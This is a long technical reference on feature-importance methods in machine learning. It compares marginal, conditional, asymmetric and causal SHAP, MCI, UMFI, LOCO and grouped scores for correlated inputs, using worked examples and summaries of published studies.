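In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on a problem where the right answer is known from how the data were generated. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99 per cent, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five inputs.

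Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP did worse because it fills in some of a case's inputs with values from another case, which often produces a mixture of zeros and ones and so creates new outliers.

Conditional SHAP also has a clear meaning when the model is as good as possible, because the average prediction given some inputs is then the best prediction anyone could make from those inputs. Frye and colleagues checked this on drug-use survey data, predicting LSD use from ten yes/no inputs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the inputs and divided the gains in accuracy with the Shapley formula. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest that used all ten inputs. In the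 terms used at the start of this reference, conditional SHAP measures something close to predictive information, while marginal SHAP measures model reliance.

### Manipulation through unrealistic inputs

Because marginal SHAP evaluates a model on combinations of inputs that do not occur, a developer can change the scores without changing the decisions real people receive. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They produced a second network that made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of people. The marginal importance of sex was zero in the second network, but its conditional importance was similar in both networks.

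The second network no longer responded to the sex column, and in that narrow sense its marginal score was correct. But its predictions had hardly changed, and other columns can carry the same information. An auditor who relied on the marginal score would have concluded that the network did not depend on sex at all.

A conditional score does not settle the matter either. Suppose X2 in the running example is a sensitive attribute and X1 is a legitimate reason for the decision. Conditional SHAP gives X2 a share of 0.45 only because the two are correlated. It would give X2 the same share if X1 were an improper stand-in for X2, so the auditor still has to judge whether using X1 is justified.

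Chen and colleagues show that conditional SHAP can credit an attribute that the model doesn't use as an input. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other inputs. This can help reveal that an input is standing in for an excluded attribute, but they note that simply checking correlations can too. It also means that conditional shares depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation.

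### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general. They recommend marginal scores for explanations meant to be "true to the model" and conditional scores for explanations meant to be "true to the data", and they test each on a suitable task.

The first task used a logistic regression that predicted default on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by SHAP share, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression an input's marginal share equals the drop in log odds when that input is set to its average and the others stay fixed. Real applicants usually cannot change one input at a time. Asking for a smaller loan, for example, also reduces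 the instalment.

The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and trained a lasso to predict it. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP gives some credit to genes that the lasso dropped but that are correlated with ones it kept. Using marginal SHAP with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, gave a similar improvement. Some of the advantage of conditional SHAP therefore comes from compensating for the choice of a lasso.

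The same model and data can call for different explanations in different settings. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that returns its first input and ignores a correlated second one. In a court, the first input is whether a convict has reoffended before and the second is race. The convict needs to know that the model does not use race. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and the output is heart attack risk. A patient may benefit from learning that obesity matters, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

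They solve this by reporting conditional SHAP in two parts: the direct effect of entering an input's value, and the effect of what that value implies about inputs that are still absent. In the running example, all of X1's 0.55 is direct and all of X2's 0.45 comes from its correlation with X1, so the reader can see that the model does not use X2.

In the hospital example, however, correlation is not enough, because losing weight helps only if obesity raises the heart rate. If a third factor caused both, conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit and the patient would get bad advice. Michiels and colleagues accept that using causal relations would be more intuitive, but say that analysts often do not know them.

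### Asymmetric and causal SHAP

Two further versions use whatever causal knowledge is available. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional averages but give up the symmetry axiom by restricting the orders in which inputs can enter. In their main version, known causes must enter before their effects. They argue that symmetry is undesirable when one input fully determines another, because an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause. An analyst who prefers explanations in terms of immediate causes can instead require effects to enter first.

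In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) keep all the orders in which inputs can be added but change the averages. They average over the values the absent inputs would take if somebody set the known inputs in the real world. Setting an input changes its effects but not its causes.

Many writers call marginal SHAP "interventional", which makes it easy to confuse with causal SHAP. The intervention in marginal SHAP is a change to the numbers entered into the model, as Janzing and colleagues propose. Causal SHAP is about changes to the real quantities that those numbers describe.

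The table gives the shares of X1 and X2 in the running example, again with both inputs at 1, under three explanations of their correlation.

| Version | X1 acts on X2 | X2 acts on X1 | A hidden cause acts on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Asymmetric | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Causal | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |

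If X1 affects X2, asymmetric SHAP allows only the order that starts with X1, so X1 gets all the credit. Causal SHAP also gives X1 all the credit, because setting X2 to 1 would not change X1, and the average prediction with only X2 known is therefore 0.

If X2 affects X1, setting X2 to 1 raises the average of X1 to 0.9. Asymmetric SHAP adds X2 first, so it credits X2 with 0.9 and X1 with the remaining 0.1. Causal SHAP averages this order with the reverse order, in which X2 adds nothing. If a hidden common cause affects both inputs instead, neither input comes before the other, so asymmetric SHAP averages both orders and still credits X2. Causal SHAP gives X2 no credit in this case, because setting X2 would not affect X1.

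None of the versions can give every input its full effect. If X2 acts on X1, raising X2 by 1 raises the prediction by 0.9, and raising X1 by 1 raises it by 1. These effects add up to 1.9, but the shares must add up to 1. Asymmetric SHAP gives X2 its full effect and reduces the share of X1, while causal SHAP reduces both.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for October and high for December. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric SHAP mostly credited the season, as the root cause, and causal SHAP credited both season and temperature.

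Asymmetric SHAP can also change sharply when the analyst declares a causal link between inputs that have no effect on each other. In the earlier example of predicting whether exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads, each toss gets a share of ¼ when the prediction is 1. If the analyst declares that the first toss comes before the second, the first toss's share falls to 0 and the second's rises to ½, even though the first has no effect on the second. Causal SHAP still gives each toss ¼.

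Asymmetric and causal SHAP both need only a partial causal order of the inputs, not a complete causal diagram. In an analysis of census data using asymmetric SHAP, Frye and colleagues required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict several of the later inputs. For causal SHAP, the analyst must also decide whether inputs at the same stage of the order are correlated because they influence one another or because they share a hidden cause.

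This knowledge is about how the inputs relate to each other, and the shares still describe the model's prediction. Heskes and colleagues write that each share is meant to estimate an input's total effect on the target, but that requires the model to describe how the target responds to its inputs. If the target affects X1, which affects X2, causal SHAP gives X1 a share of 1, although changing X1 would not change the target.

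### Estimating conditional SHAP

Like general dominance, SHAP needs a value for every set of inputs. Kernel SHAP, a common method, reduces the work by sampling some of these sets. It then uses weighted regression to choose shares that, for the known inputs in each sampled set, add up as closely as possible to the average prediction for that set.

The main difficulty of the conditional version is that every set of inputs needs its own conditional distribution, even when fewer sets are sampled. Few cases in the data will match the case being explained on ten or fifteen inputs at once, and with continuous inputs usually none match exactly. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe two general approaches in *shapr*.

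One approach draws values for the absent inputs that are plausible given the known ones, as conditional importance does, and averages the model's predictions. A joint normal distribution needs only one table of means and covariances for every set of known inputs, but it can be badly wrong when inputs are skewed. A Gaussian copula models each input with its own distribution and uses the normal model only for the dependence between inputs. Other methods give more weight to real cases that resemble the known values, or train a neural network to generate the missing values.

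The other approach trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the known inputs alone. In the running example, a regression of the predictions on X2 would have a slope of 0.9, which gives the conditional average needed in the first table. This avoids modelling the whole distribution, but it requires either a separate regression for each set of known inputs or one flexible model that handles all the sets. Frye and colleagues developed both kinds of method for complex data and found that predicting the output directly was more accurate and stable but less flexible.

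Errors in these estimates change the scores. If the analyst estimates the correlation in the running example as 0.8 instead of 0.9, the share of X2 falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Strong correlation also makes sampling sets less efficient. In a linear example with three inputs, Chen and colleagues found that conditional shares took longer to converge as the correlation rose.

Most software avoids these problems by computing marginal scores. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all the packages they reviewed compute only marginal scores, so they wrote their own package, shapr, to compute conditional ones. The widely used Python package shap includes a method for tree models, TreeSHAP, with two settings. The "path-dependent" setting is meant to estimate conditional values but is often severely biased, and the "interventional" setting computes marginal ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional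 Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) states that recent releases use the marginal setting by default. Two analysts who report "SHAP values" for the same model may therefore have computed different quantities, so a report should name the version and the setting.

### Confidence intervals for conditional scores

Gnasso's September 2026 paper also gives confidence intervals for a global version of conditional SHAP. The score for a set of inputs is the average squared gap between the model's full prediction and its average prediction given only those inputs. The Shapley formula divides the total reduction in this gap among the inputs. For the correct model in the running example, the resulting scores are 0.595 and 0.405, the same as under general dominance.

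The estimate works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts. For each part, fit a model of how the inputs depend on one another to the other two.
2. For each case, add the inputs in 30 random orders and draw 20 sets of plausible values for the absent inputs at each stage.
3. Estimate the squared gap before and after each input enters, and take the difference.
4. Average these differences over orders and cases. The standard error is their standard deviation across cases divided by the square root of the number of cases.

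Step 3 needs a correction because the average of 20 draws contains random error, and squaring the gap turns that error into a bias. With only X2 known in the running example, the true squared gap averages 0.19, but the simple estimate averages 0.1995. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes a gap from each and multiplies the two gaps. The errors in the two gaps are independent, so they don't bias the product.

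With 500 cases and independent inputs, the 95 per cent intervals for conditional SHAP scores contained the true score in 91 to 96 per cent of simulations. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained it only 73 and 68 per cent of the time, and larger samples did not fix this. The estimates still approach the right values, but the standard errors are too small, because the conditional distributions become nearly degenerate and the theory's assumptions fail. The intervals are therefore least reliable when inputs are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between versions of SHAP matters most. When correlations reach about 0.9, Gnasso recommends a bootstrap standard error or a single score for the correlated group.

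Precise intervals do not resolve the disagreement between versions of SHAP, because the versions measure different quantities and their results can both be correct. In another simulation, the model was 2·x1 + x3, and an unused input, X2, had a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The true conditional scores are 2.72 for X1 and 1.28 for X2, and the true marginal scores are 4 for X1 and 0 for X2. The conditional interval for X2 excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets, while the marginal interval did so in 5 per cent of them.

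### A limit that does not depend on correlation

Even with uncorrelated inputs, SHAP may not show how a prediction would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the share it would get as the only input of its own function.

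Choose a case, an input and a small range around that input's value. Then choose any two ways in which the prediction might vary over that range, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the shares and tries to tell which behaviour the model has. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all falling models, that the user recognises the model as falling, and specificity is the equivalent for rising models. Tossing a coin already reaches the theorem's limit, with ½ for each. The theorem assumes that the model class, like ordinary neural networks, is flexible enough to combine rising or falling behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear shapes outside it. It also assumes that some of the cases used for the average lie outside the range.

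An input's share depends on the model's behaviour far from the case being explained, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a small change in that input. Suppose a model has one input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the case to be explained has the value 0. By completeness, the input's share is the prediction at 0 minus the average prediction. The models x and −x both give a share of 0, although one rises with the input and the other falls. Adding 1 to either model's predictions wherever the input exceeds 0.5 raises the average by 0.25 and lowers the share to −0.25, although the predictions near 0 stay the same.

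Marginal and conditional SHAP are identical when there is only one input, because it has nothing to be correlated with. Correlation breaks linearity, which takes conditional SHAP outside the theorem as stated. In the running example, X1 would get a share of 1 if it were the only input, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.55. Falling outside the theorem doesn't help a user who wants to predict the effect of a change, since conditional SHAP gives X2 a share of 0.45 even though X2 has no effect on the output.

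The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not show that SHAP is misleading for a typical one. For linear models, marginal shares show the direction of each effect, which is partly why they worked in the loan experiment. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used SHAP to judge whether raising an input would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did little better than guessing on both questions. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images.

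They recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly on many changed inputs. For a loan applicant who wonders whether to ask for less, that means entering a smaller loan and the instalment that goes with it, then looking at the new prediction.

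## Should copies of an input share credit or each keep all of it?

General dominance and conditional SHAP split credit equally between exact copies of an input. Both methods' scores must add up to a fixed total, so each new copy leaves less for the others. Whether this is a fault depends on whether importance scores should add up to a fixed total.

### How copies dilute a Shapley score

Catav and colleagues give an example with three independent yes/no inputs, where each answer is equally likely:

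Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3)

They measure predictive information with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the target. The three inputs together provide 0.95 bits, which the Shapley formula divides as follows.

| Inputs | Each copy of f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With three extra copies of f1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Adding the copies moves f1 from first place to last, although its relation to the target has not changed. The scores of all four copies total only about 0.59, which is less than f1's original score. The other inputs gain credit because they are more useful when they enter after a copy of f1, which now happens more often.

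A biologist who suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease might measure many proteins related to that mechanism. The more of these proteins the biologist measures, the less important each one looks, which worries Catav and colleagues.

Imperfect copies have a similar effect. In another of their examples, the target equals X1, and every other input is half of X1 plus independent noise and has a correlation of 0.5 with X1. The Shapley score of X1 is 0.48 of the explained variance with nine such inputs and 0.11 with 99, and it approaches zero as their number grows. But the average of many such inputs almost determines X1, so X1 does become dispensable. X1 also still scores far higher than the others, which score about 0.009 each when there are 99.

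### Marginal Contribution Feature Importance

Catav and colleagues propose a score that copies cannot dilute, called Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI). It is the largest gain that an input brings to any set S of the other inputs:

MCI(j) = max over S of [V(S and j) − V(S)]

Here V(S) can be the explained variance, as before, or another measure of predictive information. In the running example, each input adds the most when the model has no other inputs, so X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0.81.

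They derive MCI from three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: an input's score is at least the gain from adding it to all the other inputs.
- Elimination: removing other inputs from the data never raises an input's score.
- Minimalism: the score is the smallest one that satisfies the first two axioms.

Only MCI satisfies all three axioms. If we remove every input except j and those in some set S, the first axiom requires j to score at least V(S and j) − V(S) in this smaller problem. By the elimination axiom, j must score at least as much in the full problem. This holds for every S, so j's score cannot be below its largest gain. That largest gain, which is the MCI score, satisfies the first two axioms, so it is the smallest score that does, as minimalism requires.

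MCI also has duplication invariance, meaning that adding a copy of an input leaves all existing scores unchanged. The original can replace the copy in any set without changing the set's value, so adding the copy cannot increase any input's largest gain. The next table adds an exact copy of X1 to the running example.

| Score | X1 before | X2 before | X1 and its copy, each | X2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
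| General dominance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.27 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |

After the copying, the MCI scores add up to 2.81, but the explained variance is only 1, so the scores are not shares of it. A defender of sharing would reject the elimination axiom, which says that a new measurement can raise the importance of an old one but never reduce it, even if it makes the old one unnecessary.

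Catav and colleagues prove that an input's MCI equals its solo score, the amount it contributes alone, when inputs can only make each other less useful. The two scores differ when inputs work in combination. In the earlier example with two coin tosses, each toss has a solo score of 0 but an MCI of 1 bit.

### How MCI performed in tests

In one simulation, Catav and colleagues set the target to 3A + 2B + C, where A, B and C are independent. The inputs were 12 noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. Shapley scores ranked the copy of C first and the copies of A last, because A's 9 units of variance were split among 12 copies, giving each about 0.75, while the other inputs got about 1 each. The MCI ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the intended order, compared with −0.68 for the Shapley ranking.

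They also predicted deaths among 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections. Adding five measurements related to the red blood cell count roughly halved that count's Shapley score but raised its MCI by about a third. In six public datasets, they added three copies of the top-ranked input. Its Shapley score fell in all six, though it lost first place in only two. The MCI scores barely changed.

These tests mainly confirm a property that MCI has by design. A more informative test used data from 571 breast cancer patients, with ten genes known to be related to the disease and 40 chosen at random. All of the top three genes by MCI were among the known ten, as were two of the top three by Shapley value. But ranking genes by how well each predicts on its own did as well as MCI for the top three, and almost as well further down the list.

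### Ultra-marginal feature importance

Janssen and colleagues criticize MCI because it needs a model for every set of inputs, can miss interactions between correlated inputs, and can credit inputs unrelated to the target.

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) illustrates the last problem. Suppose smoking causes both cancer and gum chewing, and doctors recommend gum for earaches. A gum chewer without an earache is then more likely to be a smoker than one with an earache. If the data do not record smoking, earaches help predict cancer once gum chewing is known, so they get a positive MCI despite being unrelated to cancer.

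Janssen and colleagues propose ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) instead:

1. Remove from every other input whatever depends on the input being scored.
2. Measure how well these cleaned inputs predict the target.
3. Add the input being scored, measure again and take the difference.

In the earlier heartbeat example, MCI gives 1 to the channel that contains the brain signal and 0.5 to the channel that records only the heartbeat. To score the second channel, UMFI removes the heartbeat from the first, which leaves the pure brain signal. The second channel adds nothing to that signal, so it scores 0. The first channel scores 0.5.

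UMFI gives the inputs in the running example the same scores as MCI, 1 and 0.81. If all the variables are jointly normal and the score is explained variance, an input's UMFI score equals the variance it explains alone, so ranking inputs by the strength of their correlation with the target gives the same order. UMFI is therefore mainly useful when inputs interact or have curved relations with the target.

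In one simulation, Janssen and colleagues used two pairs of correlated inputs, with an extra interaction within the first pair. MCI gave all four inputs about the same score. It can detect the interaction only by adding one input to a set that contains the other, and the overlap between the two reduces the gain. UMFI correctly ranked the first pair higher.

They also repeated the breast cancer test after shuffling the 40 random genes to break any link with the disease. An approximate version of MCI gave all 40 a median score above zero, probably in part because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. UMFI with linear regression gave 39 of them a median score of zero. In an hour, exact MCI could score 19 inputs and UMFI at least 3,000.

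However, UMFI scores varied much more between runs. Both cleaning methods that Janssen and colleagues tried also left some of the dependence in a hydrology dataset whose inputs overlapped more, and the treatment of copies matters most in this kind of data.

### Four cases with independent inputs and exact copies

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that neither LOCO nor the Shapley value handles correlation well. Their example is

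Y = β·X1 + γ·(X2 + … + Xd) + noise

where every input has variance 1. The table gives the importance of X1.

| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | Squared coefficient of X1 | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ = 0 | independent | β² | β² | β² |
| 2 | γ = 0 | exact copies | β² | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0 | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0 | exact copies | 0 | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

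Verdinelli and Wasserman give the Shapley value in case 4 as γ²d², which is more than the total explained variance. All the inputs are equal in this case, so the target is (d − 1)γ·X1 plus noise, and the explained variance is γ²(d − 1)². Each of the d inputs gets an equal share of this, because the Shapley value satisfies efficiency and symmetry. With ten inputs and γ = 1, the total is 81 and each input gets 8.1, but the printed formula gives each input 100. The correction doesn't change their point that X1 can get a large score when its coefficient is zero.

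But cases 2 and 4 produce exactly the same data when β = (d − 1)γ, so no score computed from the data could credit X1 in case 2 and not in case 4. Their objection is therefore best understood as an objection to reporting any definite number.

### Objections to Shapley's axioms

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether axioms for dividing the winnings of a team suit a statistical model:

- The axioms refer to every set of inputs, although most sets predict poorly. Why should anyone care how a score behaves on models nobody would use?
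- Importance need not add up, especially when inputs interact.
- It is unclear whether an input with ten times the Shapley value is ten times as important, whereas a LOCO score is simply a rise in error.

The first objection applies to MCI too, since an input's largest gain may come from adding it to a very poor model.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three other axioms. A score should be zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on the input. It should not change when only the dependence between that input and the others changes, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. In the running example, these axioms give scores of 1 and 0 at any correlation below 1, so X2 gets no credit as a stand-in. They admit that the third axiom is debatable, and their preferred score, normalised LOCO, does not always satisfy the second.

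Harel and colleagues prove that MCI and SHAP each conflict with another reasonable requirement. MCI conflicts with the requirement that a global score equal the average of the local scores. Suppose that an input adds 1 when used alone and 0 after the other inputs in half of the cases, and the reverse in the other half. Its largest gain is 1 in every case, so its local scores average 1. But its average gain is ½ in either position, so its global MCI is ½.

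The requirement for SHAP is that each input's importance in a perfect model should equal its importance in the data. If the data contain height in both centimetres and inches, one perfect model may use only centimetres and another only inches. In each model, the unused column's score is zero. The scores for the data would have to match both models, so both columns would get zero.

### When scores have to add up

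Sharing credit is appropriate when there is a fixed sum to divide. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market where shops could sell records of their foot traffic to a logistics company, which pays according to how much the records improve its forecasts. The market divides the payment among the sellers. If two shops sold identical records and each received their full value, the market would pay out twice what it collected.

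However, sharing credit also rewards copying. The Shapley formula gives two shops with identical records half of the payment each. If one shop lists its records twice, each of the three listings gets a third, so that shop receives two-thirds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose a different notion of fairness for goods that anyone can copy freely.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the Shapley value has this weakness whenever gains diminish and copies add nothing. LOCO does not reward copying, but it would pay both shops nothing. The Banzhaf value, which averages an input's gains over all sets of the other inputs with equal weight, does not reward copying either. It pays each of the three listings a quarter, so the copying shop still gets half, but the other shop's payment falls from a half to a quarter and a quarter of the money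 is left over.

### Choosing a rule by purpose

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms and the floor area, which carry overlapping information. It argues that whether an importance score should discount the overlap depends on the objective.

In gene screening, each copy should keep its full score. Otherwise, a gene could drop off the list of candidates just because the laboratory also measured similar genes. But near-copies can then fill the top of the list, so the ten highest-ranked genes may all carry the same signal.

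Someone buying measurements needs to know what each would add to the ones they already have. In the running example, X2 adds 0.81 for a buyer who has no measurements and 0 for one who already has X1. The general dominance share of 0.405 is wrong for both buyers. Catav and colleagues also advise against using a score like MCI to select inputs, because a buyer needs only one of two copies.

*MCIR* (2026) proposes a score that gives an input no credit if a chosen set of neighbouring inputs already contains its information. The analyst's choice of neighbours can then affect which of two copies keeps its credit. This does not matter to a buyer, who can use either copy, but it could mislead a scientist.

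An auditor who wants to know how a fixed model uses its columns should measure model reliance, which gives no credit to a copy that the model ignores. An auditor looking for stand-ins for a sensitive attribute would do better to give each copy full credit, because with shared credit a developer could make each stand-in look unimportant by adding more of them.

Du and colleagues recommend their method, DFI, for such audits. In one of their examples, DFI gives each of two exact copies the full explained variance, because the quantity they share serves as a latent variable. But with DFI's default map, normally distributed near-copies split the credit, as they do under relative weights, so an auditor who wants full credit for every stand-in cannot rely on that map.

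## When is it better to score correlated inputs as a group?

When several inputs carry the same information, an analyst can often learn how much they matter together but not how much each one matters. In the running example, removing X1 and refitting the model lowers the explained variance by 0.19, while removing only X2 doesn't lower it at all. Removing both lowers it by 1, which is all the variance the model explains.

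Grouping can change a ranking. If the model again includes an independent third input, X3, with a coefficient of 0.5, X3 scores 0.25 when removed. It ranks first if the analyst removes one input at a time, but X1 and X2 score four times as high when removed together.

The group's score is also steadier, because it depends mainly on the sum of the coefficients, which the data determine well. At a correlation of 0.99, the small sampling error that moved almost all the weight from X1 to X2 raises the variance explained by the pair from 1 to only 1.02. Even when the inputs are exact copies, the variance they explain together is identifiable.

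### Shuffling or removing a whole group

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) extends the usual importance scores to groups. To shuffle a group, the analyst moves all its columns together, so each case receives a complete set of values from one other case. For example, a loan amount stays with its instalment. Shuffling still breaks the link between the group and the inputs outside it, so extrapolation remains a problem if those inputs are correlated with the group.

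The table shows the rise in error for three linear models of the running example, at a correlation of 0.9. The models' errors on real cases are within 5 per cent of one another.

| Coefficients | Shuffle X1 | Shuffle X2 | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 1.5, −0.5 | 4.35 | 0.45 | 2.1 |

The score of X1 varies eightfold between models, while the score of the pair barely changes.

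Leave-one-group-out importance applies LOCO to a whole group. Leave-one-group-in importance compares a model that uses only that group with one that always predicts the average. Au and colleagues suggest the second score when a budget allows only one set of measurements, such as those from a single medical device.

### Groups in the Shapley formula

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies conditional SHAP to groups by treating each group as a single player. All of a group's inputs become known together, and the usual formula divides the prediction among the groups. This also saves a great deal of computation. With 50 inputs in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than 10¹³.

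A simpler method is to compute a SHAP value for each input and add up the values within each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent of one another and the prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Otherwise they can differ.

The version of the running example with two idle inputs, X2 and X3, shows why. Every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. The analyst groups X1 with X2 and leaves X3 on its own. The next table shows how the explained variance of 1 is divided. It includes the Owen value, which divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members.

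| Input | Ordinary Shapley value | Groups as players | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.446 | – | 0.382 |
| X2 | 0.277 | – | 0.213 |
| X1 and X2 together | 0.723 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| X3 | 0.277 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Grouping the other two inputs raises X3's share. X3 adds 0.81 when it enters first and little or nothing otherwise. Grouping reduces the number of players from three to two, so X3 enters first in half of the orders instead of a third.

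The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that its shares add up to the total, and that it equals the Shapley value when every group contains a single input. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) illustrates it with fraud detection, where several warning signs may belong to the same channel of evidence. But in the table, the Owen value ranks the idle X3 above X1, the only input that affects the target, because the grouping separates X3 from inputs that carry the same information.

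Jullum and colleagues measured how much the two ways of scoring a group differ. They simulated ten normally distributed inputs, divided into three groups or five pairs. In one experiment, inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.87, and the correlation between groups ranged from 0 to 0.9. The models contained interactions only within groups. When the correlation between groups was low, the two methods gave similar results, despite the strong correlation within groups. Every increase in the correlation between groups widened the gap when there were three groups, but with five pairs the gap widened only when that correlation was strong.

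Interactions between groups can also cause a gap. If a prediction is the product of three independent inputs with mean 0, two of them in the same group, each input gets a third of the credit. Adding up the shares gives that group two-thirds, but treating the groups as players gives it half. An interaction between just two inputs causes no gap if the inputs are independent, because each input's group gets half under both methods. Au and colleagues derive the same result.

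One simulation result conflicts with this. For a non-linear model with interactions between pairs of inputs in different groups, Jullum and colleagues report a large gap even when all inputs are independent. Exact Shapley values would agree in that case, so the gap must come from the calculation, perhaps from the random draws used to estimate the averages.

### Selecting groups with a penalty

The penalty that makes the group lasso keep or drop whole groups is

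λ · Σ_g w_g · √(sum of squared coefficients in group g)

where w_g is a weight for group g. The square root has a sharp corner only where all the group's coefficients are zero. The penalty can therefore hold the whole group at zero, but once one coefficient is non-zero, it no longer holds the others there. With λ = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the running example gives coefficients of 0.68 for X1 and 0.26 for X2, whereas the ordinary lasso keeps only X1. The group lasso drops the pair only if λ is at least 1.35, and then it drops both.

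*GRASP* (Luo, Li and Cao, 2026) combines this penalty with SHAP to choose inputs from health survey data for predicting deaths. The method trains a boosted tree model, averages the absolute SHAP values of each input, then averages these scores within each group. Groups with higher scores get a smaller penalty in a logistic regression.

GRASP kept 23 inputs on average, while the lasso kept 44. GRASP also selected inputs more consistently, scoring 0.593 on a measure of consistency against the lasso's 0.382. A boosted tree model predicted about equally well with either set of inputs, classifying 89.7 per cent of people correctly with GRASP's and 89.5 per cent with the lasso's. However, Luo and colleagues did not compare GRASP with a plain group lasso, so it is unclear whether the SHAP weights helped or the grouping alone was enough.

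Averaging SHAP values within a group also brings back dilution. If ten copies of a column share the credit for one signal, their average is a tenth of the group's total, so GRASP penalises the group more than it would penalise a single column with the same information. Treating each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation would avoid this.

### How do analysts form groups?

One approach is to group inputs using knowledge of the subject. For a model of house prices, Jullum and colleagues suggest groups such as the attributes of the house, its location and its past sales. Columns that encode a single variable also belong together, such as the yes/no columns for its categories.

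Another approach is to form groups from the data, using a clustering algorithm that starts with each input in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Similarity can be measured by absolute correlation or by mutual information, which also detects curved relations. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes groups formed with mutual information. The algorithm produces a tree of possible groupings, and the analyst must choose where to cut it.

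Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to avoid choosing a single group. They start with the input of interest and compute its LOCO score, then repeatedly add the input most correlated with the group and recompute the group's score until the group contains every input. Apart from estimation error, the score cannot fall as the group grows. A sharp rise shows that the model had been using the latest addition in place of the group's other inputs when they were left out.

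In the running example, the curve for X1 goes from 0.19 to 1 and the curve for X2 goes from 0 to 1. Both end at 1, so an idle input can appear to belong to an important group only because it is correlated with an important member.

### What can go wrong with groups?

Inputs do not always fall into clear groups. Suppose five inputs form a chain in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, inputs two steps apart have 0.64, and the two ends have 0.41. If the analyst joins any two inputs correlated above 0.7, all five form one group, including the weakly correlated ends. If every pair in a group must exceed 0.7, the analyst has to separate some neighbours and keep others together, although all neighbours are equally correlated. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, object to such cut-offs because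 a cut-off treats correlation as either present or absent, and the threshold may be subjective.

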